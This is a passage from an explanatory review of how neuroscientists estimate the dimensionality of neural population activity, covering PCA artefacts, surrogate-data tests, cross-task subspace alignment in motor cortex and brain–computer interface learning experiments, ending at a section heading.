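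The same study distinguishes raw variance from the variance that neurons share. If every neuron fired independently, each new neuron would add a dimension of raw variance but no shared variance. In *Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep* (2026), which recorded from six mice, two components explained 68% of the shared variance but roughly 44% of the total variance, because shared variance made up only about 66% of the total.

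A single estimate of dimensionality can also obscure a change of brain state. Most anaesthetics make neurons switch on and off together, which probably explains why activity in the visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques looked low-dimensional. Awake animals change state too. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026) analysed 26 recordings from the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a treadmill in front of a blank grey screen. The activity stayed roughly steady for a while and then changed abruptly, so the study recommends measuring dimensionality both within and across states.

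For example, suppose a neural population spends half its time in each of two states, whose average activity patterns are 10 units apart. Within each state, activity varies along one direction with a variance of 1, and the two directions are perpendicular to each other and to the line between the averages. The pooled data have variances of 25, 0.5 and 0.5 along their three principal components, so their participation ratio is 1.08. The first component explains 96% of the variance but only separates the two states. All the variation within each state lies in the other two components.

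### Oscillations that come from the method

PCA can also produce patterns that researchers could mistake for discoveries. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that smooth signals, or similar signals shifted in time, can have oscillating principal components even when nothing in the data oscillates. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe such components as "hallucinated structure".

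Consider a neuron that fires one burst per trial, at a different time in each of four trials:

| Trial | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In trial 4, the burst wraps around from the last moment to the first, which keeps the arithmetic exact. The columns here are moments instead of neurons, so each component is a pattern over time.

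After the analyst subtracts each column's mean of 0.5, the covariance is 0.25 for a moment with itself, 0 for neighbours and −0.25 for moments two steps apart. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) gives the same pattern halved, (0.5, 0, −0.5, 0), so the pattern is a principal component with a variance of 0.5. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is another, with the same variance, and together they explain all the variance. Each is one cycle of a wave, and the second lags the first by a quarter of a cycle, even though the neuron fired only single bursts.

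The same happens in longer recordings whenever the covariance between two moments depends only on the gap k between them. Call this covariance c(k). Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave cos(ωt) gives

Σₖ c(k) cos(ω(t + k)) = cos(ωt) × Σₖ c(k) cos(ωk)

because c(k) and c(−k) are equal and the sine terms cancel. The result is the original wave multiplied by a constant, so the wave is a principal component and the constant is its variance. In a smooth signal, c(k) is large for small gaps. A slow wave barely changes over those gaps, so slow waves have the largest variances and come first. Sine and cosine waves of the same frequency have equal variances, so they come in pairs, and plotting one against the other gives a circle that an analyst could mistake for rotating activity.

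In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derives the corresponding result for physical systems whose statistics are the same at every position. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one random signal, and their principal components were sine waves. Real recordings don't wrap round, so their waves are only approximate, especially near the ends of a trial. The components still explain as much variance as PCA reports, but their shape alone doesn't show that the brain contains an oscillator.

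Transformers can produce a similar illusion. Each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, so vectors from successive layers resemble each other even if the additions are random. The essay *the purposeful drunkard*, on the forum LessWrong, warns that such a random walk through the layers can look patterned in a PCA plot without reflecting anything systematic about how the model processes its input.

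### Comparing a recording with surrogate data

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a test of whether a pattern in a population is more than a by-product of simple correlations. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* explains why ordinary shuffling is not enough. Shuffling the time points preserves the correlations between neurons but destroys the smoothness of activity over time, and shuffling the task conditions does the reverse. Their test instead uses surrogate datasets that match the recording's averages and its correlations across neurons, time points and conditions, but are otherwise random. The analyst runs the same analysis on the recording and on many surrogates. If the pattern is no stronger in the recording, the simple correlations are enough to explain it.

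Researchers have used the test mainly on rotations, in which a population's activity circles through a plane as the animal moves. Dyer and Kording note that jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for such planes, can find rotations where none exist. Elsayed and Cunningham found stronger rotations in recordings from monkeys' motor cortex during reaching than in the surrogates. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* used the same approach in people with paralysis to check whether rotations during speech were surprising given the smoothness of the activity.

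A negative result is harder to interpret because it can depend on how many neurons are analyzed. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021), rotations were significant in the full population but not when the analysis included only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals. The test also can't show that a recording has surprisingly few dimensions. The surrogates preserve the correlations between neurons, so their principal components have about the same variances as the recording's.

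### Curved surfaces and the accuracy of estimates

The waves that PCA finds in shifted signals also explain why it can greatly overcount the dimensions of a curved surface. In many brain areas, neurons' tuning curves for a variable such as position or direction are approximately shifted copies of one another, so the principal components are again waves. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, show that the number of components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance is inversely proportional to the width of the curves. With several variables, the waves combine, so if one variable needs ten components, two need roughly 100 and four roughly 10,000. De and Chaudhuri prove that for many common codes the number of components grows at least exponentially with the number of variables, even with no noise and unlimited data.

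Nonlinear methods avoid this problem but have others. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) tested several estimators on simulated recordings of known dimensionality. They sampled firing rates from a monkey's motor cortex to create 3 to 40 independent signals, mixed these into 96 channels, and in some versions made the result nonlinear with an exponential function.

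On noiseless data with six true dimensions, every method was accurate when the data were flat. When the data were strongly curved, the linear methods overestimated the dimensionality, sometimes by 400% or more, while the nonlinear ones remained accurate or nearly so. But noise with only 1% of the signal's power made the two best nonlinear methods overestimate by about 200%, to roughly 18 dimensions. Removing noise first helped, especially with a neural network used to find signals shared by two halves of the channels.

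The nonlinear methods also underestimated dimensionalities above ten, and every method failed above 20. A low nonlinear estimate can therefore mean either that the activity has few dimensions or that it has more than the method can estimate accurately. Altan and colleagues suggest using a nonlinear method to reduce the data to the estimated number of dimensions, then checking how much variance remains. If too little remains, they recommend reporting the linear estimate as an upper limit, though that limit is reliable only when the true dimensionality is below 20.

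A newer method extends the range somewhat. Fadanni and colleagues ran the estimator that they had used on recurrent networks on the same simulated recordings:

| True dimensionality | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, flat data | 3.0 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 16.7 | 29.4 |
| Estimate, curved data | 2.8 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 20.7 | 17.2 |

On curved data, the procedure was accurate up to 20 dimensions, but its estimate for 40-dimensional data was lower than its estimate for 20-dimensional data. Including the neighbourhoods it normally discards as unreliable raised the 40-dimensional estimate to 48.7.

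### What remains of the dispute

Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, argues that reports of high- and low-dimensional activity probably do not really conflict, because researchers use the word "dimensionality" for several quantities, including embedding dimensionality and intrinsic dimensionality. Both can be useful. If someone folds a printed page into an origami crane, finding the wings requires the three-dimensional shape, but reading the text requires unfolding the page into two dimensions.

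Perich's example from the brain is a recording of grid cells, neurons in the rat's entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as the animal explores. Under PCA, the activity of hundreds of these cells mostly occupied about six linear dimensions. A nonlinear method then showed that the activity lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A position on a torus can be given by two coordinates, the doughnut shape needs three dimensions, and the torus in the recording extended across about six. Perich considers two, three and six all valid answers for the dimensionality and thinks the best one depends on the experimenter's goal. The animal's position could be decoded very accurately from the two-dimensional description, but the shape may matter for understanding how other brain areas read the cells.

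Under careful definitions, the 128 flat dimensions in the spontaneous recording are compatible with a surface that has far fewer, but definitions alone can't establish whether such a surface exists. Fadanni and colleagues examined this question in different recordings by Stringer and colleagues, in which mice saw 2,800 natural images. They analysed one mouse and first removed activity unrelated to the images. Explaining 95% of the remaining variance took about 1,200 principal components, and the participation ratio was around 140. If the activity had lain on a strongly curved surface with few dimensions, their estimator should have returned a much lower number. It gave 215 and 189 in the two recordings and detected no significant curvature.

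Another nonlinear method gave only about 55 and 30, but Fadanni and colleagues attribute this to the method's known tendency to underestimate high dimensionalities. Their results favour a genuinely high-dimensional response to natural images, although the curved simulations went no higher than 40 dimensions. Whether curvature appears may also depend on the brain area and state. In *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows*, Bouss, Nestler and colleagues (2025) found curved surfaces in recordings from the visual cortex of resting macaques, and some of these surfaces corresponded to having the eyes open or closed.

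Researchers also still disagree about the timescale. Humphries expects a truly low-dimensional structure to appear at many different time-steps, but shorter steps usually add noise that could hide it. Perich doesn't say whether any particular brain area is high- or low-dimensional, but expects both the flat and the intrinsic dimension counts to be higher than those from early experiments, which mostly used constrained laboratory tasks.

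## Animal recordings: do the dimensions found in one task hold in others?

Perich expects richer behaviour to raise the dimension counts. Experimenters can test this by recording the same animal in several tasks, and can also check whether the dimensions that summarise one task still capture the activity in the next. Most of the evidence comes from the motor cortex. In early comparisons, related tasks had much the same dimensions, but recordings of more neurons and more varied movements have since shown large changes between tasks.

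### Similar dimensions in related tasks

Researchers often estimate that about 10 to 12 dimensions describe the activity in monkeys' motor cortex during reaching. In *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (2018), Gallego, Perich and colleagues tested whether such dimensions hold when the task changes. They recorded from the hand area of the primary motor cortex in three monkeys. In some sessions, the monkeys controlled a cursor by pushing with the wrist held still, moving the wrist freely or moving it against an elastic load. In others, they squeezed a tube or picked up a ball and dropped it elsewhere.

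The electrodes detected between 45 and 91 units per session, where a unit is one neuron or a few whose signals the electrode can't separate. The activity of single units changed a great deal between tasks. The correlation between a unit's activity in two tasks averaged only 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks.

The subspaces changed much less. Gallego and colleagues kept the first 12 principal components of each task, which held about 73% of the variance. When they projected the activity from one task onto another task's components, those components captured 83% as much variance as the task's own components did. The three smallest angles between the subspaces averaged 8°, 11° and 15°, far below the thresholds for statistical significance of 31°, 39° and 45°. The muscles' principal components were less alike across tasks than the neurons' were, so similar muscle activity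 doesn't explain the result.

But they compared wrist tasks only with other wrist tasks, and grasping tasks only with other grasping tasks. They had recorded the two kinds of task from different monkeys or with different electrode arrays, so they could only conjecture that wrist and grasping tasks would resemble each other. They also cite a study of mice in which the subspaces for reaching and for walking on a treadmill were at right angles. They suggest that the motor cortex is less directly involved in treadmill walking.

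Shared subspaces also occur in tasks that involve more than movement. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2026) found that monkeys switching between tasks represented stimulus features and actions in subspaces shared across the tasks. The monkeys appeared to combine these subspaces according to which task they believed they were doing.

### Similar activity in different animals

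A summary can even carry over from one animal to another after some adjustment. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, compared recordings from three monkeys reaching to eight targets. No neuron in one monkey has an exact counterpart in another, so they couldn't compare the subspaces directly. They reduced each recording to ten principal components and applied canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of signals as correlated as possible.

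After this alignment, activity from two monkeys was almost as strongly correlated as activity from two subsets of the same monkey's trials. A decoder trained on one monkey predicted a second monkey's hand movements nearly as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey. Safaie and colleagues also found preserved activity in mice pulling a joystick, in the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex), and in monkeys planning a reach but not yet moving. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* reports that decoding across animals also succeeded after alignment in less constrained behaviour.

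This similarity depended on the animals doing the same thing, however. When Safaie and colleagues analysed wrist and grasping tasks like those in the 2018 comparison, activity was much less similar between two related tasks in one monkey than between two monkeys performing the same task. The alignment is also a form of refitting, because the analyst needs recordings from both animals, matched by movement and by moment, to find the transformation. Without that transformation, decoding was poor. These results show that different animals' activity can have the same shape, but not that a summary fitted to one recording will work unchanged on another.

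### An index of how far two subspaces overlap

The 83% in the wrist and grasping tasks is an example of the subspace-alignment index, which measures how well the components from one condition capture the activity in another. For conditions A and B, it is

alignment(A, B) = tr(V_Bᵀ S_A V_B) / tr(V_Aᵀ S_A V_A)

Here S_A is the covariance matrix of the activity in A, and the columns of V_A and V_B are the first k principal components of A and B. The trace, tr, sums the variance along each set of k components, so the numerator is the variance in A that B's components capture, and the denominator is the most that any k directions could capture. The index is 0 if B's components capture none of the variance in A and 1 if they capture as much as A's own components do.

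The index can be low even between two stages of a single reach. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another. The monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for it. Most neurons were active during both the wait and the movement, but the first ten components from one period captured very little of the variance in the other. The index was therefore close to zero, lower than for random directions within the space the activity occupied. Components fitted to the movement can miss most of the preparatory activity a few hundred milliseconds earlier.

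The index measures only variance, so it can be high even when the summary isn't faithful. Under shift A in the theoretical example, the original plane captures a variance of 11 and the refitted plane captures 14, so the index is 0.79 even though the proxy's R² has fallen to 0.22. Under shift B, the index is exactly 1, but R² is 0.36.

### One direction of force, more than 75 dimensions

We would expect two tasks that use different muscles to involve different neural dimensions. In *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills*, Amematsro, Trautmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem with a task that required force in only one direction. Two monkeys pushed forward on a handle that didn't move. Pushing harder raised a Pac-Man icon on a screen, and the monkeys had to keep the icon on a scrolling path of dots. The paths required 12 different patterns of force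 from one monkey and 11 from the other, including constant forces, ramps and waves of up to three cycles per second.

The output is simple because the arm stays still and the main muscles work together, but the patterns call for different kinds of control. A monkey can follow a slow pattern by watching for errors and correcting them, but it has to recognise a fast one and produce it from memory. Amematsro and colleagues call the neural computations behind such abilities subskills. They predicted that each subskill would have its own dimensions, even though the direction of force never changed.

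They analysed 1,257 cortical neurons in one monkey and 864 in the other, pooled over many sessions. They also recorded 134 motor units, each consisting of a neuron in the spinal cord and the muscle fibres it controls. Four components explained 90% of the variance in the motor units, while the cortical neurons required more than 75 in each monkey. This doesn't contradict the limit that Gao and colleagues derived, neural task complexity, because that limit depends on the extent of the task and the smoothness of the activity rather than on the number of directions of force.

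To measure alignment, Amematsro and colleagues grouped similar force patterns and kept 15 components for each group, more than the 10 to 12 usually assumed. They corrected for noise by comparing separate halves of the trials. The alignment index averaged 0.41 in one monkey and 0.51 in the other. It was lowest, at 0.14, between constant forces and fast waves in the first monkey, but it was 0.81 in both monkeys between slow waves and slow ramps. For motor units, the index averaged 0.85 and never fell below 0.75.

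Components that were active only at certain moments accounted for much of this variety. Amematsro and colleagues found them with sparse component analysis, a relative of PCA that favours components that are inactive part of the time. They could resolve about 26 components in one monkey and 24 in the other, but each force pattern used only six or seven on average. One group was active only while the force rose slowly, and another only while it fell slowly. Removing the slow-rise group from the decoder's inputs impaired its estimates of slowly rising forces. An analyst might still dismiss any one component as minor, because each held only 1.1% to 6.3% of the captured variance.

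The monkeys also learned an inverted version of the task, in which pushing harder moved the icon down. The researchers inverted the icon's paths too, so both versions required the same forces. The neural activity traced almost the same shape in both versions, but in a different place and partly different dimensions. By contrast, when one monkey had to push up to 67% harder to reach the same height, its neural activity changed much less. The activity therefore depended more on how the monkey controlled the icon than on how hard it pushed.

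A single weighted sum of neurons still estimated force with an R² of 0.99 in one monkey and 0.96 in the other, although the direction defined by those weights held at most 13% of the variance in the first and 7% in the second. One set of weights also worked for the normal and inverted versions together. An analyst who kept only the largest components would mostly be following the subskill and could lose part of the more stable force signal.

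### Why earlier tasks looked stable

Amematsro and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments compared tasks that reuse the same subskills. Their index of 0.81 for slow waves and slow ramps is close to the 0.83 for the wrist and grasping tasks. Where earlier tasks clearly required different subskills, such as walking and pulling a lever, the muscles differed too, so researchers could attribute the new dimensions to the change in output. Amematsro and colleagues add that about 100 neurons are too few to resolve activity as varied as they found.

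The dots were also a different colour in the inverted task, so Amematsro and colleagues can't rule out a direct effect of what the monkeys saw. They consider it unlikely because their earlier work found the same neural activity when different visual cues prompted the same reach.

A defender of neural manifolds could also reply that the 75 flat dimensions may contain a curved surface with a much lower intrinsic dimensionality. *Neural manifolds*, an essay in The Transmitter defending the manifold view, predicts that the intrinsic dimensionality will prove much smaller than the number of neurons. The force-tracking results don't exclude such a surface, but force can't be its only coordinate, because the same force occurs with different neural activity in the normal and inverted tasks. Amematsro and colleagues accept that a low-dimensional surface may describe a single subskill, but they doubt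 that one surface could describe all subskills, because animals can combine them in ways that produce activity nobody has yet observed.

### Motor cortex in flying bats

The force task required long training, whereas *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats* (Styr, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied a movement that animals perform naturally. The researchers recorded 2,813 units from the wing area of the motor cortex in five bats flying around a large room. Each bat settled into a few favourite paths and repeated them very precisely, beating its wings about eight times a second and adjusting the shape of each beat.

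About half the units were silent on at least half of the wingbeats. If the cortex mainly followed the rhythm of the wings, a few patterns would repeat on every beat. Styr and colleagues used a variant of PCA to separate the activity common to all the beats on a path from the activity specific to particular beats. The common activity accounted for only 3.6% of the variance on average, compared with 49% to 77% for the corresponding activity in earlier laboratory tasks.

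On one path, with 203 units recorded, the first ten principal components explained about half the variance and the first 75 explained 90%. Across 20 paths, the number of components needed to explain 90% averaged 48.5% of the number of units. Styr and colleagues describe this as several times higher than in constrained tasks, but the percentage depends on how many units the experimenters record. Seventy-five components are 37% of the bat's 203 units, but would be only 6% of the first monkey's 1,257 neurons in the force task.

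Noise also adds dimensions. The dimensionality remained high when Styr and colleagues kept only the most consistent units and when they modelled the noise. But an analysis restricted to activity that units share gave an average of 20 dimensions and a maximum of 28, which is still above the usual estimate for reaching but far below the PCA figures.

The order in which units fired did not transfer between flight paths. When Styr and colleagues sorted the units by firing time on the flight from a feeder to a perch, the sequence disappeared on the flight back. On two paths that started alike and then separated, each unit's activity was similar at first and then diverged, at a different moment for each unit.

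The activity tied to the wingbeat rhythm did transfer. Some units fired at a consistent point in the wingbeat throughout a flight. A decoder trained on these units during one path could predict wingbeat phase on another, with a median normalised R² of 0.63 over 22 pairs of paths. A summary based on this rhythm would therefore hold fairly well across flights, but it would leave out most of the activity that distinguishes one wingbeat from the next.

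### Do the recordings from walking monkeys disagree?

*Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* seems to contradict the force-tracking study. The paper reports recordings from two monkeys walking along a corridor, along a horizontal ladder, over stairs, over obstacles and on a treadmill. The electrodes covered the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, the primary motor cortex, and the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body. The paper concludes that the manifolds change substantially between tasks in the premotor cortex but not in the other two areas.

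The dimension counts support this contrast. A single task needed two to four dimensions in any area. All five tasks together needed 8.1 in the premotor cortex, compared with 5.3 in the primary motor cortex and 4.8 in the somatosensory cortex. But the alignment index for the primary motor cortex was 0.47, between the two monkeys' averages in the force task:

| Comparison | Area | Size of recording | Components per condition | Average alignment |
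|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related wrist tasks, or related grasping tasks | Primary motor | 45–91 units | 12 | 0.83 |
| Groups of force patterns | Primary motor and premotor | 1,257 and 864 neurons | 15 | 0.41 and 0.51 |
| Five walking tasks | Premotor | 48 electrodes | Enough for 90% of variance | 0.38 |
| Five walking tasks | Primary motor | 48 and 64 electrodes | Enough for 90% of variance | 0.47 |
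| Five walking tasks | Somatosensory | 64 and 32 electrodes | Enough for 90% of variance | 0.56 |
| Preparing and making a reach | Primary motor and premotor | 127 and 98 neurons | 10 | Near 0 |

The two studies therefore disagree less about the primary motor cortex than their conclusions suggest. The walking study calls it stable compared with the premotor cortex, while Amematsro and colleagues call it flexible compared with the motor units and with the idea of a single preserved manifold. The index of 0.47 in the walking study reflects a real change between tasks, since noise alone would have left it at about 0.95.

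The number of neurons helps explain the gap between 5 dimensions and more than 75. To compare areas fairly, the walking study repeatedly sampled 32 electrodes from each, so it could not have found more than 32 dimensions. Its smoothing lowered that limit to about seven for a single task. The force study used a 25-millisecond filter, compared with 128 milliseconds in the walking study, and its trials lasted at least 2.25 seconds. If both papers define filter width the same way, smoothing limited the force study to about 90 dimensions for even the shortest trial.

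Neuron counts are a weaker explanation for the low alignment in the force task. When Amematsro and colleagues reduced the cortical recording to the size of the motor-unit recording and used the same number of components for both, the cortical alignment remained far lower. Recording size does affect the index, though, because a randomly oriented subspace with k dimensions captures an average of k/N of the variance from N units. For 12 dimensions and the average of 66 units in the wrist and grasping tasks, this is 18%. Dividing by the 73% that a task's own components captured gives an index of about 0.25 by chance. With 15 dimensions and 1,257 neurons, a random subspace captures about 1% of the variance. The value of 0.83 is well above chance, but the chance level for that measurement is higher than it would be in the larger recording.

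The clearest evidence that the choice of tasks matters comes from within the force study. With the same neurons and the same number of components, the index was 0.81 for one pair of conditions and 0.14 for another. Gallego and colleagues might also have found a wider range if they had been able to compare wrist tasks with grasping tasks.

Electrode location may also contribute. Amematsro and colleagues describe their results as findings about the primary motor cortex, but they also recorded from premotor sites, where they say the neurons respond very similarly. In the walking monkeys, the premotor cortex was the least stable of the three areas, so pooling it with the primary motor cortex could have lowered the alignment in the force task.

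### Decoding muscles in a task the decoder has not seen

Training a decoder on one behaviour and testing it on another checks a summary more directly, because it measures errors in the output rather than lost variance. In *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity*, Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) recorded from the motor cortex and 16 arm and hand muscles of two monkeys in six tasks. In the laboratory, the monkeys sat in a chair and squeezed a cylinder, pinched a small block or picked up food pellets. In a large cage, they squeezed a copy of the cylinder, picked up pellets or grasped bars as they walked.

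Linear decoders trained on a single task predicted muscle activity well in that task, but none was accurate in any other task, and some R² values were negative. Decoders did not transfer between the chair and the cage even for the same type of grasp.

Ma and colleagues then trained decoders on all six tasks. One of these was piecewise linear. It reduced the activity to 12 principal components, divided the reduced data into clusters and fitted a separate linear decoder to each cluster. At each moment, the cluster nearest to the current activity determined which decoder to use. The table compares it with a single linear decoder and with a recurrent network:

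| Decoder trained on all six tasks | R², monkey T | R², monkey P |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear decoder | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Piecewise linear, 2 clusters | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Piecewise linear, 10 clusters (T) or 12 clusters (P) | 0.69 | 0.64 |

The clusters had no sharp boundaries, but they corresponded roughly to tasks or phases of tasks, such as shaping the hand before a grasp. The 12 components were used only to choose a decoder, which then used the activity from all the electrodes. A low-dimensional summary can therefore help identify what the animal is doing even if it doesn't contain everything needed to predict muscle activity. Choosing among decoders in this way resembles Humphries's suggestion that a circuit might switch between several low-dimensional systems.

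When Ma and colleagues left one task out of the training data, all three types of decoder failed on it. The piecewise decoder could interpolate among familiar behaviours, but neither it nor the recurrent network could extrapolate to a new one. Predictions were also less accurate for spontaneous behaviour such as grooming and scratching, partly because the muscle signals were often weaker.

High alignment doesn't prevent such failures. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which neither linear nor recurrent decoders of muscle activity generalised across wrist tasks with different loads. Those tasks were much like the ones for which Gallego and colleagues found shared subspaces in 2018. In the 2018 study, a decoder that used two target-related components was more than half as accurate as one that used all 12, but its training data covered every wrist task, so it didn't have to extrapolate.

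The force-tracking results suggest one reason for the failures. A set of weights that works in every condition may exist, but data from one condition may not be enough to find it. If a component is silent throughout the training task, the data can't show what weight it should have, so many decoders fit the data equally well but produce different outputs once the component becomes active.

Movement timing appears to generalise better than the details of muscle activity. Researchers trained a decoder on the walking monkeys' corridor data to detect when a foot touched or left the ground, then tested it on the other four tasks. Removing the components that behaved similarly in all five tasks greatly reduced its accuracy, while removing the task-specific ones did not. The difference between the two kinds of component was less clear for muscle activity and joint angles. The researchers needed data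 from all five tasks to identify the common components, so someone with only the corridor data could not have known which ones to keep.

More varied training data can make adaptation easier. In *RPNT*, Fang and Orsborn (2026) trained a transformer on recordings from multiple monkeys, tasks and cortical sites, then fine-tuned it to decode movement. It outperformed existing decoders in tests across sessions, types of behaviour, animals and sites. Because fine-tuning uses further recordings, these results don't show that the original model could decode a new behaviour without them.

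### The choice of stimuli in vision research

In vision research, the stimuli limit what experimenters can find. One example is the motion-sensitive retinal cells mentioned earlier, which Ölveczky, Baccus and Meister described in *Segregation of object and background motion in the retina* (2003). Small eye movements constantly shift the whole image across the retina, so motion alone doesn't mean that something in the scene has moved. These cells respond strongly when their small patch of the image moves differently from its surroundings, and weakly when everything moves together.

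A single bar on a blank screen can excite such a cell, but it doesn't reveal the comparison with the background because there is no background pattern to move. A grating that fills the screen moves the patch and its surroundings together, so the cell may just seem unresponsive. Striped patterns can reveal the cell's function without photographs if the patch and the background move independently. In their review *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (2022), Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch examine the wider assumption that findings from spots and gratings carry over to natural scenes, and describe how experiments with natural stimuli have refined and extended those findings.

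The set of stimuli also affects the number of dimensions in the visual cortex. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Stringer and colleagues, 2019) reported the responses to natural images that Fadanni and colleagues later reanalysed. Stringer and colleagues showed the mice each image twice and counted only the variance that recurred. The variance of the n-th principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so it declined slowly across many small components. The same pattern appeared after they removed the similar decline in variance from the images themselves.

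They also proved a limit on how slowly the variance can decline if small changes in the image are to cause only small changes in neural activity. For a set of images that varies along d dimensions, the variance of the n-th component must fall faster than

1 / n^(1 + 2/d)

When d is large, the exponent is close to 1, as it was for the natural images, but the variance must fall more steeply when d is smaller. Stringer and colleagues confirmed this prediction by showing the mice simpler sets of images.

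If the variance of the nth component falls as 1/n, an analyst who measures 1,000 components needs about 470 of them to explain 90% of the variance. The number drops to about 40 at the limiting exponent for d = 4, which is 1.5, and to two at the limiting exponent for d = 1, which is 3. A researcher who showed only gratings at different angles might therefore conclude that the visual cortex has few dimensions, when the limit came from the stimuli.

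### What recordings alone cannot settle

When a pattern of activity is absent from a recording, the circuit may be unable to produce it, or the task may not have required it. Perich and Narain (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, define a manifold as the set of states available to a population under internal constraints, such as its wiring, and external ones, such as the animal's behaviour. A recording reflects both kinds of constraint. Gallego and colleagues argue that wiring is the more likely explanation for their shared subspaces, because by-products of one task would probably not persist in others. But the tasks might also have shared a method of control, as Amematsro and colleagues propose, and the recordings fit either explanation.

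Safaie and colleagues trained pairs of recurrent networks to produce nearly identical outputs while penalising similarity in their internal activity. The networks succeeded with clearly different activity. Similar movements therefore don't guarantee similar activity in two animals, but when the activity is similar, we can't tell from the similarity which features of their brains produce it.

Decoding also can't show which activity the spinal cord uses. Amematsro and colleagues could easily decode force from the monkeys' motor cortex, and their decoder became less accurate when they removed some components from the calculation. But they didn't change the brain activity itself, and the spinal cord might use a different combination of neurons that carries the same information. To find out which patterns a circuit can produce and which ones affect behaviour, experimenters have to change the activity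 directly or use a brain–computer interface to reward the animal for producing patterns it doesn't normally use.

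## Interventions: pushing brains and models outside their usual activity

An intervention is a stronger test than decoding, which can't show which activity a system uses. In an intervention, the analyst changes one thing and sees what else changes. For example, if a pattern in a monkey's motor cortex correlates with force but doesn't help produce it, imposing that pattern will not move the muscles.

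An intervention is also a distribution shift, since it takes the system away from its normal conditions. Suppose a unit's activity normally stays between 0 and 1, and a later part of the system responds only when that activity exceeds 5. Setting the unit to 10 has a large effect on the output, but this effect plays no part in the system's ordinary behaviour.

Neuroscientists can avoid imposing artificial activity by using a brain–computer interface (BCI), which moves a cursor according to an animal's neural activity. The experimenters write the formula that turns activity into movement, so they know it exactly. They can then change it and see whether the animal finds activity that works with the new formula.

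### Controlling a cursor through ten dimensions

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used this method to test whether a low-dimensional subspace limits what a monkey can learn. They recorded 85 to 91 units in the primary motor cortex of two monkeys. Each day they counted spikes in 45-millisecond steps and used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that models variation shared among units, to find a ten-dimensional subspace. They called it the "intrinsic manifold", although it is flat and its ten dimensions are not an estimate of intrinsic dimensionality.

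The BCI first reduced the activity of all the units to ten numbers, called factors, and then turned the factors into the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity. The monkeys used it to move the cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. They had up to 7.5 seconds for each attempt, but usually took about one second with the original mapping.

After 400 trials with one monkey and 250 with the other, the researchers changed the mapping without warning. In some sessions, they shuffled the ten factors before the second step. The monkey could still succeed with patterns from the original subspace, but those patterns now moved the cursor differently. In other sessions, they shuffled the units before the first step, so good control required patterns outside the subspace.

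An example with three neurons shows the difference. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 always fire at the same rate, while neuron 3 varies separately, so the activity lies in a plane. At first, the cursor's speed depends on the average of neurons 1 and 2. If the speed is then made to depend on neuron 3, the monkey can use patterns it already produces. If it is made to depend on neuron 1 minus neuron 2, every familiar pattern gives a speed of zero, and the monkey has to make the two neurons fire at different rates. The real mappings were less extreme, because Sadtler and colleagues chose ones that let familiar activity move the cursor, though badly.

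The monkeys had 600 or 400 trials to learn each new mapping. They regained good control when the mapping lay inside the subspace, but their performance remained impaired when it lay outside. The analysis covered 42 inside-subspace sessions and more than 50 outside-subspace sessions. When the original mapping returned, the monkeys briefly performed badly after inside-subspace sessions, which suggests that they had to undo what they had learned. They showed no such impairment after outside-subspace sessions.

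Sadtler and colleagues checked whether the outside mappings were harder for some other reason. The two kinds of mapping caused similar initial drops in performance, lay at similar angles from the original mapping and required similar changes in the tuning of individual units. For one monkey, however, the outside mappings could differ from the original along an average of 39 dimensions, compared with ten for the inside mappings, so the monkey may have had more possibilities to search when learning the outside mappings. The researchers removed this difference for the second monkey by shuffling units in ten groups, and the result was the same.

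The result doesn't depend on motor cortex having exactly ten dimensions. The best estimate ranged from 4 to 16 across days and averaged 9.8, but a ten-dimensional model was nearly as good as the best one on almost every day. Sadtler and colleagues say they can't determine the area's true dimensionality, partly because it probably depends on what the animal is doing.

This is stronger evidence for Humphries's strong principle than a count of dimensions would be. The subspace predicted what the monkeys could learn under a mapping they had never used, so it described more than the recordings it was computed from. But the monkeys' difficulty in leaving the subspace doesn't prove that the circuit computes with those ten dimensions, or that the motor cortex can't produce other patterns in other circumstances. In the force-tracking experiments, monkeys used partly different dimensions for different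 patterns of force. Sadtler and colleagues tested whether monkeys could produce unfamiliar patterns on demand, within a few hours, to control a cursor.

### Old patterns within hours and new ones within days

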